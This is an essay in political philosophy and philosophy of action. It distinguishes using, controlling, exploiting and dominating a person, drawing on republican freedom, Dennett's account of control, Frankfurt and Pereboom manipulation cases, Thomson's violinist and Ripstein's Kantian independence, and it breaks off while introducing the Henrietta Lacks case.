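# Being used as a resource and being controlled: is exploitation by a more powerful agent domination?

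## Use, control, exploitation and domination: what the words mean

A stronger party can use a weaker one, control her, exploit her or dominate her. People often use these words interchangeably, since a slave-owner does all four at once. Political philosophers distinguish them but disagree about how they are related, particularly about whether exploitation by someone more powerful is a kind of domination and whether it takes away the exploited person's freedom.

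Two cases show why use and control need separating. In the first, a night nurse draws a little blood from a sleeping patient without asking, and sells it. The patient wakes up rested, never finds out, and spends the next day as she would have anyway. The nurse has used her as a resource without controlling her decisions. In the second, an arranger secretly decides which job a man takes, whom he marries and what he has for lunch. The arranger plants a thought, watches what the man does, and plants another if he strays, but gets nothing out of it, not even amusement. It is hard to name one thing that both victims have lost, though we may be inclined to say that both have lost some freedom.

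### The terms

Using someone as a resource means drawing a benefit from her body, labour, data or causal effects, whether or not this changes what she decides. *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* defines the most neutral sense of "exploitation" in almost the same way, as the extraction of benefits from some source. Most use of this kind is innocent. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a driver who finds his way through dense fog by following another car's taillights. The driver behind benefits without making the driver in front worse off. Feinberg called this "harmless parasitism", and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Exploitation* repeats the example.

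To control someone is to steer her towards states the controller chooses, usually by monitoring the result and correcting it. This is roughly how the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the word. For example, a father controls his toddler when he follows her round a park and turns her back each time she heads for the road.

Power over someone is the ability to get her to act, or to act for a different reason, whether or not anyone exercises it. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, gives the example of a well that A owns. The law fully enforces her ownership, and B needs water and has no other source. A has power over B even before she asks him for anything, and B is vulnerable to A. Vulnerability is exposure to loss, such as a farmer's exposure to drought. It is relational when another agent has the power to cause or prevent the loss. Power over people need not be sinister. A teacher who shows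 a pupil a better way to solve an equation gets him to think something he would not otherwise have thought, and the political theorist Rainer Forst counts that as power too.

Exploitation is harder to define. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) equates it with taking unfair advantage of someone, or using her vulnerability for one's own benefit. It sets aside the chess player who exploits a hole in his opponent's defence, whom nobody blames. An exploiter must also gain, or at least intend to, so senior doctors who merely insult medical students are abusing them, while a hospital that saves money by working its interns through the night for low pay may be exploiting them.

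Beyond this, the definitions differ. The older version of the entry collects sixteen of them. Stephen Munzer defines exploiters as using people "as a tool or resource" in a way that seriously harms them, while Feinberg holds that exploitation can occur with no harm and with full consent. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, defines exploiting someone as making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This definition doesn't assume wrongdoing, so we then have to explain why exploitation is usually shameful. Here, as in most moral argument, exploitation means taking wrongful advantage of another for one's own benefit, typically by using a vulnerability.

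The night nurse certainly used her patient. Whether she also exploited her depends on the definition. On Wood's definition she probably did, since a sleeping person is very vulnerable. But Vrousalis holds that theft and exploitation are distinct, and that someone who punches you in the street and runs off with your purse has not exploited you just by doing that. If taking blood from a sleeping person is a kind of theft, it may not by itself be exploitation either.

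Domination, finally, is a term from republican political philosophy, a tradition running from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the American founders. To be dominated is to be subject to another's arbitrary power to interfere. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, without being forced to answer to the interests or judgements of the people it affects. An employer who can sack anyone on a whim dominates his staff, even if he has never sacked anyone. MacRae reports in *Does domination require unequal power?* that many theorists would start from a definition like this, and that the hard questions arise immediately afterwards.

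Use and control vary independently, so they make a table.

| | Someone steers her decisions | Nobody steers her decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Someone draws a benefit from her** | A supervisor times a warehouse worker's every task, corrects her route between the shelves, and profits from her output | A driver follows her taillights through the fog |
| **Nobody draws a benefit from her** | A father turns his toddler back each time she makes for the road | A stranger walks past her in the street |

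The patient belongs in the same cell of the table as the driver in front, and the arranger's victim belongs in the same cell as the toddler. The table records only whether anyone gained from the person and whether anyone steered her, so it does not separate wrongs from innocent dealings.

### Domination as a standing power

The table omits domination because domination depends on what someone is in a position to do, which can stay the same whatever he actually does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose people have no political rights, under an imperial power that mostly leaves them alone. Suppose the empire also collects no taxes and takes no timber. Then it neither uses nor steers the colonists, and they belong with the stranger in the street. Republicans say the empire still dominates them, because it could start governing them tomorrow in any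 way it liked.

The warehouse worker might be in the opposite position. Her supervisor directs her all day and the firm profits from her work, so she is used and controlled. But if neither the supervisor nor the firm can dismiss her, dock her pay or change her hours without answering to a court and to a union that she helps to run, then on a republican view she is dominated less or not at all. Following the political theorist Frank Lovett, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) distinguishes the structure of a relationship, such as whether an employer may fire at will, from its outcomes, such as whether he does so this year.

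What makes power arbitrary is disputed, but nobody in the debate uses the word to mean random. A slave who has learned to predict his master's moods is still subject to them. Lovett holds that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the republican view, holds that the people subject to the power must themselves control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. One bad evening she asks for the key and Bob refuses. He is stopping her from doing what she wants, but he is acting on her instructions and answers to her for it, so his power over her is not arbitrary.

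Pettit also uses "control" differently. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), one agent controls another's choice if he can hinder it at will, and "standby" control requires no action. By the definitions above, someone with only standby control has power over another person but is not yet steering them.

Philosophers also disagree about who counts as dominated. Marilyn Friedman objects that if an unused capacity to interfere were enough for domination, persuasive people would dominate any gullible people they could talk out of their savings. She would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference. Dorothea Gädeke doubts that a mugger dominates merely by being a mugger. He may have what she calls an "opportunistic capacity to interfere", but in her view domination requires a social order that gives one party lower standing than the other. The same doubt applies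 to the nurse, whose chance may have lasted only one night. Andreas Schmidt argues that two perfectly matched gunslingers dominate each other. MacRae replies that dependence on an arbitrary will is not enough for domination, which is fundamentally a complaint about unequal status. We need not settle that dispute when one party is stronger than the other.

Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents, whether individual people or organised groups, can dominate. Bad weather can ruin a farmer, but it dominates him only figuratively. Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, by contrast, think social systems can dominate people even where no particular person does. Under Pettit and Lovett's restriction, something that takes from people or alters their behaviour without being an agent may be ruled out as a dominator before anyone has examined what it does to them.

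### Four ideas of freedom

Whether being used or dominated makes someone unfree depends on what freedom is. Four ideas of freedom are relevant, and each makes the answer depend on different facts about the person.

Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others with what one could do. Isaiah Berlin, who gave the idea its standard modern form, pictured a person's options as doors. To be free, she must have every door open, even those she doesn't want to go through. Otherwise, in Pettit's retelling of Berlin's argument, a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Interference can mean removing an option, but Pettit also counts penalizing it or misleading someone about what it is. When a person is being used, the question is whether the user has removed one of her options, penalized it or deceived her about it. He may have done one of these things even if she doesn't mind,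 and he may profit from using her without having done any of them.

Republican freedom is the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Pettit illustrates this by adding a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture of freedom as open doors. Every door is open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he chooses, so the person needs his permission to walk through. Applying this idea to a case of use means asking what else the user could have taken and who could have stopped him, not just how much he took. Joseph Priestley reasoned this way in 1769 about the American colonies, which were lightly taxed. He argued that the power by which the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

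In Immanuel Kant's political philosophy, freedom means independence. A person is independent when her body and property are subject to her own choice and not to another's. Whether a case of use is compatible with her independence therefore depends on whose choice determined what happened to her body or property, not on how much she lost or how many options she had left. Kant's better-known rule against treating people merely as means is a separate idea, although several theories of exploitation appeal to it. On Christine Korsgaard's reading, one breaks that rule by treating a person in a way to which she could not possibly consent, with coercion and fraud as the usual examples.

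Autonomy is governing one's actions by one's own reasons and values. In Berlin's scheme, it is closest to positive liberty, or self-mastery. A person can lack autonomy with no one else involved, as a compulsive gambler who wishes he had no desire to gamble does each time he gives in. When one person uses another, the relevant question is whether the user got what he wanted by bypassing the other's reasons or by changing them. Berlin distrusted positive liberty because it gives a well-meaning ruler an excuse to coerce people in the name of what they "really" want, and then to call them free. Anyone who relies on autonomy to judge a benevolent controller has to explain how to avoid excusing the same coercion.

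### Two inferences

One can argue from exploitation to lost freedom in two steps. The first is "she is exploited, so she is dominated", and the second is "she is dominated, so she is unfree".

Vrousalis holds that wrongful exploitation involves domination, because he takes it to consist in benefiting from dominating someone. Rival theorists locate the wrong in, for instance, harm, an unfair price or an unjust distribution of property, and on those views exploitation need not involve domination. The current encyclopedia entry on exploitation mentions a buyer who gets a rich man's yacht for an unfairly low price. If that is exploitation, the seller could be exploited without being at anyone's mercy. Vrousalis would answer that an unfair offer is not exploitative unless it leaves one party at the other's mercy. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as exploitation and partly about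 why taking advantage of people is wrong.

Pettit defines being free in a choice as not being dominated in it, so for him domination entails unfreedom. Someone who thinks of freedom as non-interference has to show case by case that domination makes people unfree, and the neglected colony looks like a case where it doesn't. Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and others have argued that "non-domination" is only a roundabout term for secure non-interference. Republicans reply that a master so kind that he is unlikely to interfere is still a master. Those who regard domination mainly as an affront to equal status also have a reason not to infer unfreedom from it, because a grave wrong to someone's standing doesn't automatically make them less free.

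Either inference can fail while the other holds. Even if the yacht seller is exploited but not dominated, everyone who is dominated may still be unfree. Even if every exploiter dominates, some dominated people may still be free in the negative sense. If both inferences fail, an exploited person may still have lost her freedom in a more direct way. For example, if the patient had woken up and the nurse had held her down, the nurse would have interfered with her.

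## Puppets and hidden manipulators: when causing someone's behaviour is controlling them

The arranger in the opening cases watches his victim and plants a new thought whenever the man strays. Suppose he had planted a single thought thirty years ago and never looked again, and the man's job, marriage and lunches had all followed from it. The arranger would have caused all this behaviour, but it is less clear that he would have controlled it. Daniel Dennett argued for decades that causing and controlling are different.

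Dennett was arguing about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely or deserves blame. Compatibilists such as Dennett hold that people can act freely even if it is true. Incompatibilists often think that if events before our birth settle what we do, the past controls us as a puppeteer controls a puppet. Dennett replied that the past controls us no more than NASA engineers control a spacecraft that has drifted out of reach. The engineers sent it there, but they get no information back from it and can no longer alter its course.

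In this debate, acting freely usually means having enough control over one's own action to deserve praise or blame for it. This differs from the political kinds of freedom described earlier. A hostage can deserve blame for stealing another hostage's food, although she has almost none of those freedoms. So even if a manipulated man is not to blame for what he did, we still have to ask which of the other freedoms he has lost, if any.

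### A bullet and a drone

Dennett's definition of control in *Elbow Room* (1984) is that A controls B if A "can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants". A motorist controls her car if she can make it turn, speed up or stop as she likes. She doesn't need to be able to make it fly, because flying isn't one of a car's normal states. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card for British defence teams, quotes the definition and divides it into an intention about what the thing should do and the ability to make it do that. It adds the ethicist Deane Baker's point that a controller must also know how to use that ability. Someone who can't find a machine's unlabelled off switch doesn't control the machine, even if a better-informed colleague does.

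Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, used ballistic flight and remote control to distinguish control from causation. A woman firing a rifle picks a target, allows for the wind and squeezes the trigger. She controls where the rifle points until she fires, but once the bullet has left the barrel she can't change its path, even if she sees that it will miss because a gust has caught it or the target has stepped aside. She caused the bullet to land where it did, and she may well be to blame for the damage, but she did not control it in flight.

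Now suppose she has a drone and the same target. An onboard camera sends her pictures, and she compares the drone's position with where she wants it to be. When a gust pushes it to the left, she sees the drift, moves the stick, and checks the next picture to see whether she has corrected it enough. She controls the drone by adjusting its degrees of freedom as she goes. This is the engineers' term for the independent ways in which its state can vary, such as height, heading and speed. The drone becomes more like a bullet if the video link fails, because she can only guess at what to correct, or if the command link fails, because she can watch but not correct anything.

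Dennett (2017), in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, suggested that we each think of ourselves as a drone with its pilot on board, autonomous in the sense that "no other agent is controlling you". The wind still pushes such a drone about, but he argued that controlling a thing doesn't require controlling every cause that acts on it. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, illustrates this with a footballer who uses a wind he can't control to score from a free kick. Determinism even helps, in Dennett's view, because random interference makes things harder to control.

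On this account, a person whose behaviour has causes outside her isn't necessarily controlled by anyone, and she may still be controlled even if she governs herself. Wheeler, following *Elbow Room*, points out that one can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by controlling the surroundings it responds to. For example, if a drone navigates by lighthouses, someone who can move the lighthouses can send it wherever they want while its on-board controls work perfectly.

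### Control systems

Engineers define control more narrowly. A control system holds some measurable quantity at or near a chosen reference value, despite disturbances that would otherwise change it. To do this, it needs a way of sensing the quantity, actions that affect it, and a rule for picking the action that reduces the gap between the sensed value and the reference value. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when it senses that the room has dropped to 18°C, and turns it off when the room is warm enough.

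The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote that he didn't know how to define control. Richard Kennaway answered him with the engineers' definition and an example from slate quarrying. In winter, quarrymen traditionally left wet slabs outside so that the freezing water would split them into thin sheets. The ice caused the slate to split, but the quarrymen controlled the splitting, because they did whatever was needed to get the right kind of sheets. An avalanche that destroys a village doesn't control the village either, because it wouldn't change course if it were going to miss.

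The two definitions differ over targets. Dennett's controller can put the thing into any of its normal states, whereas a thermostat only works towards its current setting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. An office manager who chooses 20°C is in control, and the thermostat is her means. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It excludes goals that would come about anyway, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't count as control either, because the winner could not do it reliably.

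Control, like reliability, comes in degrees. *The contours of control* proposes measuring a person's control in carrying out her own intentions by how often she would succeed across a large and varied set of circumstances. The same measure suits attempts to control another person. A con artist whose story works on one person in fifty has much less control than one whose story works on nearly everybody, even if both have just succeeded in robbing someone.

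Benson-Tilsen was interested in how parts of a mind direct one another, and he wanted a looser notion of control than the engineers'. But he noticed that a loose definition can count too many things as control. If control is just making something else do something, then anyone whose message leads you to change your beliefs for good reason has controlled you. He also distinguished domination from superiority. In his terms, one agent is superior to another when its control is stronger, wider-ranging and more inventive. It dominates the other when it uses control to stay superior, for instance by weakening the other, cutting it off from whole areas of activity, or punishing it for gaining abilities. The aim is to keep the other predictable and harmless.

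A slave-owner who forbids his slaves to learn to read dominates them in Benson-Tilsen's sense as well as in the republican one. The empire that ignores its colony also dominates it on the republican view. But Benson-Tilsen's account makes domination a particular use of control rather than a standing power, so the empire dominates the colony in his sense only if it is doing something to keep the colony weak.

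### The intervener who never acts

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a case designed to refute the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In the case, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will do whatever is needed to make him perform it, whether by threatening him, giving him a potion or interfering directly with his brain. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

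Black seems to control Jones by Dennett's 1984 definition, at least in this one choice, because he can get Jones to decide as he wants. Every part of a control system is also in place. But Black resembles a thermostat that never turns the heating on because the sun is keeping the room warm. The thermostat ensures that the room stays warm without causing the warmth. If controlling someone means steering him, Black has not controlled Jones, because he has not influenced his decision. He has power over Jones, or what Pettit would call standby control.

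*Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* distinguishes positive from negative control. Jones has positive control because he can form, revise and act on his own aims. Negative control requires that nobody else be able to decide at will what his aims will be. Jones lacks it because Black either forces him to intend something or lets him intend it.

Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed. Incompatibilists have asked how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign is only a good indication, Jones could still have decided otherwise. John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that Frankfurt separated responsibility from control, but denies that this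 shows responsibility to be consistent with determinism. Determinism might threaten responsibility through what actually produces our decisions, even if the loss of alternatives does not.

Of the political kinds of freedom, Jones keeps his autonomy, because he acted for his own reasons. But he was not free in Berlin's sense to decide otherwise, because Black would certainly have stopped him if he had tried. This holds even though Jones never found out. On the republican view, Black also dominates Jones, provided that Black is accountable to nobody.

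### Four ways to make a murderer

The philosopher Derk Pereboom accepts that people can be responsible without having had alternatives, but he still thinks determinism rules out responsibility. He argues for this with four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in all four. He does not act on a compulsion, he endorses the desire he acts on, and he would have held back if he had seen strong enough reasons to.

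| Case | What makes Plum reason as he does | Does anyone control his decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Neuroscientists who can alter his brain by remote control at any time press a button just before he deliberates, knowing that this will make him reason selfishly and decide to kill | Yes. They chose the outcome and can intervene whenever they like |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time | Doubtful. They set him up in advance but do not correct him |
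| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist | No. They watched and corrected a child, and stopped long before the murder |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe | No. Nobody was aiming at anything |

Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation for this is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases. Pereboom is concerned with the kind of blame that a wrongdoer deserves simply for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not blaming him does any good. He thinks giving up that kind of blame would change how we treat criminals.

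The right-hand column of the table seems to offer compatibilists a reply to Pereboom. Plum is equally determined in every case, but other people's control over him decreases until there is none in Case 4. A compatibilist can say that the neuroscientists' control excuses Plum in Case 1 and that nothing excuses him in Case 4. Replies that accept Pereboom's verdict on the first case but deny that it extends to the last are called "soft-line" replies. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation leaves Plum without even an intentional action of his own, because the causal process running through the manipulators does not count as an exercise of his agency. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, also defends a soft-line reply.

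Pereboom answers the suggestion that Plum is excused because others control him by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance and affects Plum's brain in exactly the same way. The machine has no designer, so nobody is trying to get Plum to do anything, yet he hardly seems more to blame than before. This is a good reason to doubt that Plum is excused only because other people control him, but it gives no reason to think that he is controlled in Case 4, or that the neuroscientists and the chance machine have done him the same wrong.

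"Hard-line" compatibilists, such as Michael McKenna, start with an ordinary person in a deterministic world, who is not obviously blameless. If the manipulated Plum has every capacity that person has, he isn't obviously blameless either, and we should distrust our first reaction that the button excuses him. This position is consistent, but it means accepting that someone whose brain other people adjusted a minute ago may be fully responsible for what he does next.

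Dennett refuses to look for the exact point in the series at which responsibility begins. He points out that no reptile in the line leading to mammals had a mammal for a child, yet mammals are not reptiles. His conditions for being a fit subject of praise and blame all come in degrees. They include being well informed, being moved by reasons and "not being controlled by another agent". He agrees with Pereboom that punishment needs reform but thinks poverty and abuse are better grounds for reform than determinism.

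Whoever is right about blame, the neuroscientists in Case 1 took away Plum's independence in the Kantian sense. His brain is part of his body, and they made it subject to their choice instead of his. They also dominate him, since they can do it again whenever they like. Neither conclusion depends on whether determinism is true. In Case 2, they also altered his body without any right to, but if they can no longer interfere with him, they no longer dominate him. In Case 4, there is nobody who could have violated Plum's independence or dominated him. If he is unfree there, it is only in the sense that interests Pereboom.

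### The designed zygote

Alfred Mele, who takes no side between compatibilists and incompatibilists, devised a case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) in which nobody touches the agent's brain. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, so she can work out which atoms to assemble into a zygote to bring the event about. She makes the zygote and places it in a woman called Mary. As Diana calculated, it grows into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later thinks the matter over, judges it best to perform a certain action, and performs it, causing the event.

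Mele sets out an argument that incompatibilists could build on this. Ernie does not act freely when he does what Diana designed him to do. But there is no important difference between Ernie and anyone else who grew from a zygote in a deterministic universe. So nobody in such a universe acts freely. Compatibilists usually deny the first step. They say that Ernie reasons well and acts on his own values, and that if the same atoms had come together by luck, we would think him as free as anybody. They see no reason why what a goddess intended thirty years ago should matter. Incompatibilists agree that Diana's intention makes no difference, but conclude that an Ernie produced by luck would not be free either.

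It is hard to say whether Diana controls Ernie. She reaches her target with certainty, which fits Chin and colleagues' short definition of control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. But they also hold that being in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and Diana has no such loop once the zygote is in place. Engineers do speak of "open-loop" control, as with a toaster that heats for two minutes without checking the bread. Such a toaster burns thin slices because it can't allow for them, whereas Diana allowed for everything in advance.

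Diana's case suggests that feedback matters because controllers are normally ignorant. A pilot has to watch her drone because she can't predict the gusts. If she could predict every gust, she could program the whole flight in advance. So we can say that Diana steered Ernie's life by foresight alone and still use feedback as a test for real manipulators, since none of them knows what she knows. When a real agent starts something and then can neither observe nor correct it, the agent has at most influenced the outcome. This applies to parents, and to the programmers in Pereboom's second case if they are very clever but lack Diana's foresight. It also applies to genes, insofar as they shape an organism's design but don't adjust its behaviour afterwards.

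Diana has certainly used Ernie, since she got the event she wanted out of his life, but she has not removed any options he would otherwise have had. She dominates him at thirty if she is still nearby and able to rearrange his atoms, but not if she has left the universe. Dennett thinks determinism is usually irrelevant to freedom, but he admits that he would want it to be false if he were playing rock-paper-scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing god. An opponent who knows every move in advance can exploit a player without controlling him. Dennett thinks this is also the truth in the writer Sam Harris's jibe that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. He takes loving your strings to mean protecting them from people who would pull them, which requires keeping some of your thinking private.

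### A checklist for control

The definitions agree well enough to provide three questions that can be put to any suspected controller.

1. Is there a target? Some state of the other must be the one that the controller is trying to bring about, whether the controller chose that target or, like a thermostat, received it from someone else.
2. Does information about the result get back to the controller?
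3. Can the controller use that information to correct the other's course?

Black satisfies all three conditions without having caused Jones to do anything, so a controller who passes the test may have power over someone without steering her. To find out whether it is steering her, we have to ask whether it has corrected her behaviour or set her course in the first place.

We also have to specify what is being controlled. The night nurse wants a certain amount of blood, watches the tube fill, and moves the needle if the flow slows down, so she meets all three conditions for controlling the patient's blood. She doesn't meet the first condition for controlling the patient's decisions, because she has no view about what the patient should do in the morning.

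## A body used without consent: the violinist, the borrowed bed and Henrietta Lacks's cells

If the night nurse's patient was unfree while she slept, it must be because having one's body used is itself a way of being unfree, even when it doesn't change any of one's choices. The violinist case, the best-known philosophical example of a used body, doesn't settle this, because the person whose body is used is also held prisoner.

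Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, asks you to imagine waking up in bed, back to back with a famous violinist. He is unconscious and has a fatal kidney disease, and only you have the right blood type to save him. The Society of Music Lovers has therefore kidnapped you and plugged his circulatory system into yours, so that your kidneys clean his blood as well as your own. The hospital's director is sorry, but tells you that the violinist will die if you unplug yourself, and that he needs only nine months to recover. Thomson thinks it would be very kind of you to stay, but that you don't have to.

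Thomson was attacking the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus has a right to life. She granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person from conception, but denied that a right to life includes a right to whatever one needs to live. "Nobody has any right to use your kidneys unless you give him this right," she wrote. She argued that if only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand could save her life, she would have no right to it, even if he only had to cross the room, although it would then be indecent of him to refuse.

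### Confinement and use

In Thomson's story, you can't leave the bed, and other people are using your kidneys. Suppose instead that the Society of Music Lovers kidnaps you, discovers that a dialysis machine would work just as well, and keeps you in the bed for nine months anyway to avoid a scandal. Nobody is using you, but you still miss nine months of work, friends and fresh air. So your confinement caused nearly all the loss of options in the original story.

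Now suppose the Society uses your body for the violinist's benefit without confining you. A device links your kidneys to his blood from across the city. Nobody tells you about the link, your health doesn't suffer, and you can still do everything you could do before.

Thomson comes close to this case when she shortens the nine months to one hour, with no effect on your health. She thinks you ought to let the violinist use your body for that hour. If you refused, you would be like a boy who eats a whole box of chocolates, given to him alone, in front of his little brother. The boy is callous and greedy, but he isn't unjust, because his brother has no right to the chocolates. Thomson finds it shocking to suppose that someone's rights could fade as they became harder for others to respect. It would be just as odd if your right to refuse faded as being used became easier to bear. So the Society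 still has no right to use your body, even if the link is painless and you never discover it.

That doesn't show that the link makes you unfree, since people can violate a right without reducing anyone's freedom. A friend who promises to come to your concert and then stays at home violates your right to have the promise kept, but you are as free as you were. The link would certainly take away some of your freedom if you found out about it and couldn't end it, for instance because a court had ordered you to leave it on. But then the court order would be restricting you, as the hospital bed did.

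### A nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and napping in your bed. He brings his own sheets and a hairnet, leaves everything as he found it, and you never find out. In this case, nobody is confined and nobody's body is touched.

Ripstein was arguing against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that a state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. The nap harms nobody, yet most liberals think the law may forbid it. A defender of Mill can reply that a general ban on trespass prevents harm, because people would sleep badly if strangers could come in freely. That may justify the ban, but it doesn't explain how this stranger wronged you. Ripstein thinks he violated your sovereignty, and that protecting sovereignty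 should replace preventing harm as the basis for using state power. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) observes that defenders of the harm principle often appeal to personal sovereignty themselves, so critics can ask why they still need to appeal to harm.

In *Force and Freedom* (2009), Ripstein develops the same idea as an interpretation of Kant. Each person has one innate right, the right to independence, so far as it is compatible with everyone else's. Her body and property are her means of pursuing her ends, so anyone who uses them for an end she hasn't agreed to makes them serve his choice instead of hers. The stranger who naps in your bed therefore subjects you to his choice, in a small way. The same is true of the nurse and the Society of Music Lovers, even if the music is valuable.

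On this account, people can also harm each other without violating anyone's independence. *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy* (Zanitelli, 2022) includes Ripstein's example of a man who grows porcini mushrooms in the shade of his neighbour's dilapidated garage. The neighbour pulls the garage down, and the sun kills the mushrooms. The grower never had a right to the shade, and the neighbour hasn't used anything of his. The stranger in the bed example, by contrast, has used something of the owner's, even though she loses nothing.

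Ripstein calls this a matter of freedom because he thinks a slave is unfree even if a generous master gives him plenty of options. Someone else still has the final say over what the slave does with his body and time. If that is what's wrong with slavery, then someone who decides on his own authority what your body or bed is for does a little of what the master does all the time.

Kant, however, treats a person's body differently from property such as the bed. She has to acquire property, and in his view she holds it securely only under a legal system that settles what belongs to whom, but she has her body from the start. Hasan (2023), in *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, reads Kant as holding that touching someone's body, or something she is holding, without her consent is wrong because of her right with regard to herself. So a Kantian can explain what is wrong with the nurse's conduct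 without appealing to property law.

### Is independence a kind of freedom?

If freedom is a matter of which options are open to you, the stranger may have made you less free for an hour, because you couldn't have lain in your bed while he was in it. But suppose he had a lookout who would wake him in time if you started for home. Then, whatever you chose to do that afternoon, he would not have prevented it. If he still made you less free by taking away your option of having a bed that no stranger had slept in, then everything anyone does makes everyone else less free, because they can no longer live in a world where it didn't happen.

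The nurse did take the patient's blood. The patient could have done other things with it, such as donating it herself, but her body will soon replace it. A defender of negative freedom can admit that this is a small loss and add that losing a kidney would be a large one. On this view, the loss depends on what the victim can no longer do, so there is no loss in the case of the remote link. Ripstein thinks this view still misses something in that case.

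This is hard to defend given Ripstein's own statement that you remain independent "if nobody gets to tell you what purposes to pursue with your means". The stranger used your bed for a purpose of his own, but he hasn't told you to do anything, and you can still use the bed however you like. To count the nap as a loss of independence, Ripstein needs the further claim that you should be the only person who decides what your bed is for. That is a plausible account of owning a bed, but less obviously an account of being free.

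A similar objection applies to the appeal to autonomy. The stranger didn't affect your reasons or values, and you acted on them all afternoon. You may care a great deal about who sleeps in your bed, but a frustrated wish isn't a loss of autonomy. A teetotaller who wants his neighbours to stop drinking governs his own life just as much when they drink. The Kantian can reply that decisions about a person's own body are special. Medical ethics treats them as central to a patient's autonomy, which is why a surgeon needs consent even for an operation that is certain to do good. This reply is convincing for the body, but it widens autonomy from governing what one does to governing what others do to one's body. Autonomy in that sense is very close to independence.

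Valentini argues in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* that Ripstein's definition of freedom is circular. Ripstein wants to derive all our rights from the right to freedom, but he defines freedom as being able to use one's own means without hindrance, and we can't tell which means are a person's own until we know what that person has a right to. In one of his examples, Sam opens a shop next to John's and takes his customers by charging less. Ripstein says that John is as independent as before. He can say this only if he assumes that people are entitled to what they win in a free market, which theories of justice disagree about.

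Valentini adds that the definition has the implausible result that a justly imprisoned burglar is as free as anyone, because it counts only violations of rights as making someone unfree. She suggests that we should instead ask how much freedom people have, and use a theory of justice to decide how much they ought to have. On this approach, the prisoner has lost a great deal of freedom, perhaps rightly, while the owner of the bed has lost little or none.

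The charge of circularity is strongest against the nap example, because a bed belongs to someone only under some system of property. It is weaker against the nurse example, because theories of justice disagree far less about whether the blood in a patient's arm is the patient's than about who should own which house. A Kantian might therefore keep independence as an account of bodily freedom but stop trying to derive the rest of justice from it.

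Even for bodies, people who can't currently do anything pose a difficulty. Ripstein holds that someone who touches an unconscious woman takes over her powers for his own ends. Tadros (2011) finds this odd, since a person in a coma has no power to do anything. If the patient's powers are her present abilities, Tadros is right, and the nurse took over none of them. Ripstein could answer that her powers are the means she is entitled to direct, and that she keeps this entitlement while asleep, just as a sleeping motorist still owns the car outside. This answer works well for someone who will wake up, but badly for someone who never will and whom it would still be wrong to use. Tadros thinks it is unattractive to protect such people only as bearers of sovereignty, and concludes that the limits of criminal law depend on harm as well as on interference with sovereignty.

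### Henrietta Lacks and John Moore

Early in 1951, Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who had grown up on a Virginia tobacco farm, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore with cervical cancer. She signed a form that allowed the staff to carry out any operations they thought her treatment required. Before placing radium against the tumour, her surgeon cut two small pieces of tissue, one from the tumour and one from the healthy part of her cervix. He wanted them for George Gey, a researcher at the hospital who had been trying for years to grow human cells that wouldn't die out. Nobody asked Lacks for permission, and hospitals then had no settled practice of asking. She died that October, aged thirty-one.

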